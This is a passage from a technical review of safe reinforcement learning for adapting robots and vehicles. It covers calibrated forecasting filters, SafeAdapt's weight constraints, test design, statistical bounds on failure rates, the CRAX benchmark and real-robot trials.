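3. The system compares past forecasts with what happened and draws a region around each new forecast, large enough to have contained a chosen share of the past outcomes. This technique is conformal calibration.
4. Another network predicts a pessimistic value for the car's future distance from other vehicles, beyond a minimum that depends on speed.
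5. A filter simulates candidate manoeuvres and rejects any that would leave too little distance under some code in the region. If it rejects them all, the car takes a conservative action such as braking.

The main test is a motorway merge where conditions have a 70% chance of carrying over to the next episode. The table shows the results of adding the parts of the system one at a time, averaged over two learning algorithms with three seeds each.

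| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on the inferred code | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast added, without calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full system | 0.21% | 11.73 |

A fixed constraint prevents most collisions, and inferring the current conditions prevents more than half of the rest. Forecasting adds little until the system allows for errors in its forecasts. Conditions carry over to the next episode 70% of the time, so the best guess is often that nothing will change, and there may be little to forecast. The calibrated region lowered the collision rate by a factor of almost ten, which is consistent with the benefit of early caution in Han and Feng's work.

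However, the filter's mathematics doesn't quite match the problem. Tomashevskiy assumes that conditions stay constant within an episode, yet the filter checks the car's position $k$ steps ahead against the conditions forecast for $k$ episodes ahead. This may make the car more cautious, because later forecasts are less certain, but the gain is hard to attribute to foresight.

The system also reduced the collision rate on road layouts other than the merge, from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack. The table lists rates of 11.76% and 0.34% for a third layout, a highway, but these equal the averages of the detailed results for the merge, so they may be mislabelled.

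### Keeping old behaviour safe during an update

An adapted agent may have to return to its old environment, for example when someone repairs the robot's dead joint. By then, training may have overwritten the behaviour that was safe there. CARL's retained source data offer some protection, but no guarantee. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) guarantees that a policy stays safe in its source environment however long it trains in the next one.

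1. The designer supplies a rule that marks unsafe actions in the source environment. The system lists every state where at least one action is unsafe.
2. Starting from a policy that is already safe, it looks for the largest range around each network weight such that every policy within these ranges still picks a safe action in all the listed states.
3. The agent trains in the new environment with an ordinary algorithm. After each update, the system moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest allowed value.

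To check the ranges, SafeAdapt computes a lower bound on the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has $m$ safe actions and their total probability is above $m/(m+1)$, the most likely action must be safe. For example, if three safe actions have a total above 75%, at least one of them has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe actions together have less than 25%. The check works only if the agent always takes its most likely action.

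The experiments use small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes, which are in different places in the two environments. All three adaptation methods in the table learned to reach the new goal every time. Anisimov and colleagues then put the agents back in the original environment.

| Method | Safe runs in the original environment | Average reward there |
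|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 |

In a second game, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, all the methods remained safe on the routes they took. However, the two competing methods would have chosen an unsafe action in about 7% of the states where one was available. On larger versions of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe in the original environment, though its performance on the new task dropped modestly at 8 × 8.

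Unlike a CARL agent, the Frozen Lake agent also observes which environment it is in, so one policy can learn a different route for each. The guarantee requires a finite list of states, so most robots would need some form of discretisation, and it doesn't cover falls while the agent is learning in the new environment. To certify safety during this learning, a designer would need a rule for the environment's unsafe actions before training starts, but with a car of unknown width, the agent has to learn that rule.

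## Testing whether the adapted agent is safe

For most robots, evidence of safety has to come from tests rather than a guarantee like SafeAdapt's. An evaluator can run most of these tests in simulators. The procedure below is for model-based agents like CARL, but much of it also applies to other agents that adapt to a target environment.

### Hold out environments at several distances

The evaluator keeps some values of the hidden parameter out of training, both inside and outside the practice range, and reports the results for each value separately. An average over CARL's six target pole lengths, for example, would hide that caution helped mainly on the lengths furthest from the practice range. The half-cheetah has only one target, so its results cannot show how performance changes with distance from that range.

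A real robot may also differ from the simulators in ways that the designer never varied. In most of their simulated tests of SPiDR, As and colleagues change a dynamics parameter that stayed fixed in training, such as mass or motor strength. In their racing test, the agent trains on a simplified model of a car and then drives a version with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to satisfy the safety constraint. Plain domain randomisation violated it even when they widened the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, so varying one property more did not make up for the missing physics.

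A safety filter needs tests with different controllers, because each leads the robot into different situations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot arm that must handle an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The researchers tested the same filter with a human operator, a strong policy and a weak policy, and then with bags and backgrounds unlike those in the training data.

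The final test environments should also not be used for tuning. As and colleagues recommend setting SPiDR's uncertainty penalty on the real robot, starting high and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. This is a sensible way to operate a robot, but the trials used to choose the setting are not independent evidence that it is safe.

### Count every failure, and report what the agent achieved

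The count of failures starts with the first target episode, because the method is supposed to avoid failures during adaptation. The results should also list the first episode separately. The agent has no data from the target yet, so any safety comes from its training in the source environments.

In the appendix by Zhang and colleagues, the failure count for a pole or driving agent starts before adaptation and cannot exceed 30. The maximum for the ball task is 450. On a physical robot, failures during evaluation runs also cause damage, so the total should include them, along with failures in any target data collected beforehand.

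An agent that stands still can have a perfect safety record, and in MESA's tests CARL had few violations but made little progress. The results should therefore show how many runs completed the task safely, failed, or did neither. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports results this way for UNISafe, a filter that overrides actions when a learned world model predicts failure or is too uncertain. In one simulated task, a robot arm has to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling it. Each version started from 1,000 random positions.

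| Filter | Finished safely | Failed | Did neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Predicted failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The version that measures total uncertainty failed least often, but its lead of two percentage points over the epistemic version could be due to chance. It also finished fewer runs safely than the robot with no filter.

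CARL's reward measure, the highest reward so far, can hide a decline. If an agent earns 40, 90, 70, 30 and 20 in five episodes, the curve shows 40, 90, 90, 90 and 90. The curve also rises when the agent learns nothing. If such an agent's rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, its best reward in ten episodes will average about 131. A better report would plot every episode's reward and also give the agent's average reward over fresh runs, measured after adaptation with the agent frozen.

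Ending an episode at failure also changes what the total reward measures. In pole balancing, the agent collects reward for as long as the pole stays up, so the total mostly measures survival. In CARL's driving task, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, so crashing early can improve the total unless the designer adds a penalty for crashing. A car that stays about 2 units from the goal totals about −20 if it crashes after ten steps, but about −200 if it drives carefully for 100 steps without arriving. Reporting completion rates and the time to failure alongside the reward keeps readers from mistaking an early crash for better driving.

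### Check the danger predictor by itself

An agent with a poor danger predictor can still avoid failure by luck, or because its planner happens to choose slow routes. The evaluator can test the predictor separately on recorded steps from each held-out environment. The figures in this table are invented.

| Environment | Steps | Unsafe steps | Unsafe steps caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
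| Narrow car, inside the range | 9,000 | 90 | 81 | 90 | 98.9% |
| Wide car, outside the range | 1,000 | 110 | 11 | 10 | 89.1% |
| Both together | 10,000 | 200 | 92 | 100 | 97.9% |

The predictor misses 108 of the 200 unsafe steps, including 90% of those in the wide car, even though its pooled accuracy is 97.9%. A predictor that rated every step as safe would score 98.0%. The evaluator should therefore report, for each environment, the share of unsafe steps missed and the share of safe steps wrongly flagged.

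Only steps that lead from a safe state to an unsafe one should count as failures in this test. Otherwise the predictor can score well by recognising a robot that is already on the floor. The test should also include failures that look almost like successes. *WorldGuide* (2026) obtains these by running half-trained policies, which may let go of an object slightly too early. It uses these failures for training, but they would also make good test cases.

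Both error rates depend on the threshold. In a task with a simulated car, Seo and colleagues could calculate which states were truly safe. With a threshold calibrated on familiar data, UNISafe recognised 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of safe states recognised to 98% but cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 gave 85% for safe states and 96% for unsafe ones.

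The predicted probabilities should also match the observed frequencies, and pooling can hide errors here too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictor gives a 40% chance of being unsafe to each of 200 steps in the narrow car and 200 in the wide one. Ten of the narrow car's steps and 150 of the wide car's turn out unsafe. The pooled frequency is 160 in 400, or 40%, which matches the prediction, but the rate is 5% for the narrow car and 75% for the wide one. A model trained on pooled data without knowing the car's width may well produce this pattern.

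Even an accurate predictor needs to be tested inside the full system, because the planner may favour the few dangerous plans the predictor misses. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly argues that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that general prediction accuracy is not enough to support a safety claim.

### Work out how much a clean record proves

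If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works well when $n$ is large. If an agent has no failures in 10 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%. The bound falls to about 10% after 30 clean runs and about 1% after 300, and an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean runs to bring it down to 0.1%. A fairly dangerous agent that fails 5% of the time will still get through ten runs without a failure about 60% of the time.

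Small tests are just as weak for comparing methods. Suppose one agent fails in three of ten runs and another fails in none. Even if the two were equally safe, three failures in 20 runs would all come from the first agent about one time in ten by chance.

The bound assumes independent runs with the same chance of failure, but an adapting agent changes after each episode. Thirty episodes of one adaptation therefore provide only one sample of the first episode. To bound the risk in that episode at 1%, the evaluator has to reset the agent to its source-trained state and begin adaptation 300 times. This is easy in a simulator but usually impractical on a robot.

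Runs by the same trained agent also share its faults. Testing ten agents for 30 runs each gives 300 runs but only ten independent training results. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous agent, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten agents is dangerous. A test without failures is also evidence only about the environments it included, so 300 safe runs in narrow cars don't limit what the failure rate could be in wide cars.

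### Trace a bad result to its cause

Different faults can produce the same failure count, but a log of the predicted danger, the candidate plans and the disagreement between networks can help tell them apart.

| Fault | Symptoms | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty too small | The agent takes steps with high predicted danger when they offer a good reward, and some end in failure. | Plan again from the recorded states with the same networks and a penalty ten times as large. If the agent now chooses safer plans, the old penalty was too small. |
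| Refusal to act | There are few failures, but the agent earns little reward and many runs end when time runs out. | Compare the agent with one that stands still, then relax its caution in a simulator. If it finishes more runs with no more failures, it was too cautious. |
| All plans rated dangerous | Even the safest candidate has high predicted danger. The agent stalls or picks the plan that fails last. | In a simulator, start a controller known to work well from the same state. If it stays safe, the predictor or the plan search is at fault. If several good controllers fail, the agent was probably past recovery. |
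| Networks agree and are wrong | Failures follow low predicted danger and little disagreement. | In each held-out environment, plot disagreement against the actual prediction error. If the error grows and the disagreement does not, the networks share a mistake. |

A system often refuses to act because it rates everything as dangerous, as happened with CARL's car, which would not turn. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a similar problem with UNISafe when conditions after deployment no longer matched its world model. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, but it often did not finish the task. Its uncertainty kept crossing the threshold, so the safety policy kept taking over and the robot stalled. The researchers suspect that the ensemble disagreed more often because handling objects involves complicated contacts. Their own method uses recent observations to estimate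 how wrong the model is. In their example, the safety policy moves the arm away from a vase, and then the estimated safety rises and the task policy can continue.

Seo and colleagues also show how a wrong prediction can look normal. They trained a world model on images of a car that never showed it entering one of the two forbidden regions. When the model simulated a path into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. The predicted image resembled the training images, so checking the image alone would not have caught the error. UNISafe instead measures how much an ensemble's predictions of an action's result differ. But the researchers acknowledge that a prediction can still be wrong when the situation is classified as familiar.

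### What CRAX measures

Public benchmarks cover only part of this procedure. A recent one, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), has eight simulated tasks with three difficulty levels each. The levels change the surroundings or the rules, for example by adding hazards, lowering a speed limit or requiring a walking robot to keep more of its feet off the floor. They do not change hidden properties of the robot such as its mass or joint strength, and the main experiments train and test each agent at the same level. CRAX therefore measures how well a method learns to respect a limit in one environment, and its results provide little evidence about safety under new dynamics. The researchers tested seven safe methods, none of them model-based.

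A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode after training is below 25. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty during training, was safe in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but earned the most reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty when violations occur, was safe in 71% and earned the most reward among the safe methods in eight.

One of P3O's eight wins shows why reward and safety should be judged together. At the hardest level of the task where a six-legged robot must keep its feet up, five methods were safe but earned rewards between 0.0 and 0.1, and P3O won with 0.1. An agent trained without a safety limit earned 15.6, at a cost of 136. At the easiest level of two other tasks, even the agent trained without a limit stays within the safety limit, so staying within it is no evidence that a safety method works. An evaluator should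 therefore always include an agent that ignores safety.

Tomilin and colleagues also measure violations during training. If $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ steps, $d$ is the limit, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, their measure is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt.$$

A value of 1 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 25 per episode, on average, throughout training. On the humanoid speed-limit task, P3O scored above 1 at the easiest level, although its final cost of 19 was within the limit. The measure ignores any cost below the limit, so for an adapting robot it cannot replace a count of individual failures.

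The benchmark runs fast enough for the researchers to study how many training runs a comparison needs. At the easiest level, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree. Tuning also had a large effect. In the block-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to more than 80, which put them ahead of the previous leader.

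CRAX uses the same physics engine as SPiDR's simulated tests, which do vary the dynamics, so adding hidden changes in mass or motor strength to CRAX's tasks looks feasible.

### Trials on real robots

Tests on hardware show whether a method works under physics that no simulator includes, but they usually involve few runs. As and colleagues ran five trials per policy with a remote-controlled race car and ten with a four-legged Unitree Go1, giving every Go1 policy the same sequences of commands. The cost on the Go1 counts steps in which a joint comes too close to the end of its range, so a policy could meet the cost limit and still fall. Domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. SPiDR met the limit on both and finished every Go1 trial without falling, while RAMU, an existing robust method, followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell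 in the rest.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower and found that UNISafe prevented more collapses than a filter that ignored uncertainty. Replaying only failures is an efficient way to test whether a filter steps in, but it cannot measure how often the filter interrupts safe behaviour.

Two other projects have useful test designs, although neither focuses on safe reinforcement learning. *WorldGuide* ran each method 20 times on each of three tasks, and interleaved the methods so that gradual changes in the setup would affect them equally. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists the cause of every failure in 30 trials per model, on a robot that none of the models had trained on. The final model succeeded in 18 trials, a version with narrower training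 in 7, and the untrained base model in none. The base model and the narrower version each knocked the object over four times, so counting only those accidents would rate them equally. Most of the base model's other trials ran out of time.

The last column below shows what the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be for each number of trials if the trials were independent and none had failed.

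| Test | Robot | Trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Race car | 5 per policy | 45% |
| As and colleagues | Four-legged robot | 10 per policy | 26% |
| *WorldGuide* | Two-armed robot | 20 per task and method | 14% |
| *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* | Two-armed robot | 30 per model | 10% |
| Seo and colleagues | Robot arm | 50 replayed failures | 6% |

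Some hardware studies report violations per second instead. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a filter reduced violations on a real humanoid from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. This 92% reduction still leaves 48 violations a minute. A violation is a breach of the robot's operating constraints and not necessarily a fall, so this rate can't be compared with a share of failed trials.

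The policies and filters in the table's trials did not keep learning on the robot, so the trials do not measure the risk of adaptation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to CARL's setting. Its agent has to satisfy its constraints under every sampled dynamics model while it learns, and the paper reports safe exploration both in simulation and on real hardware.
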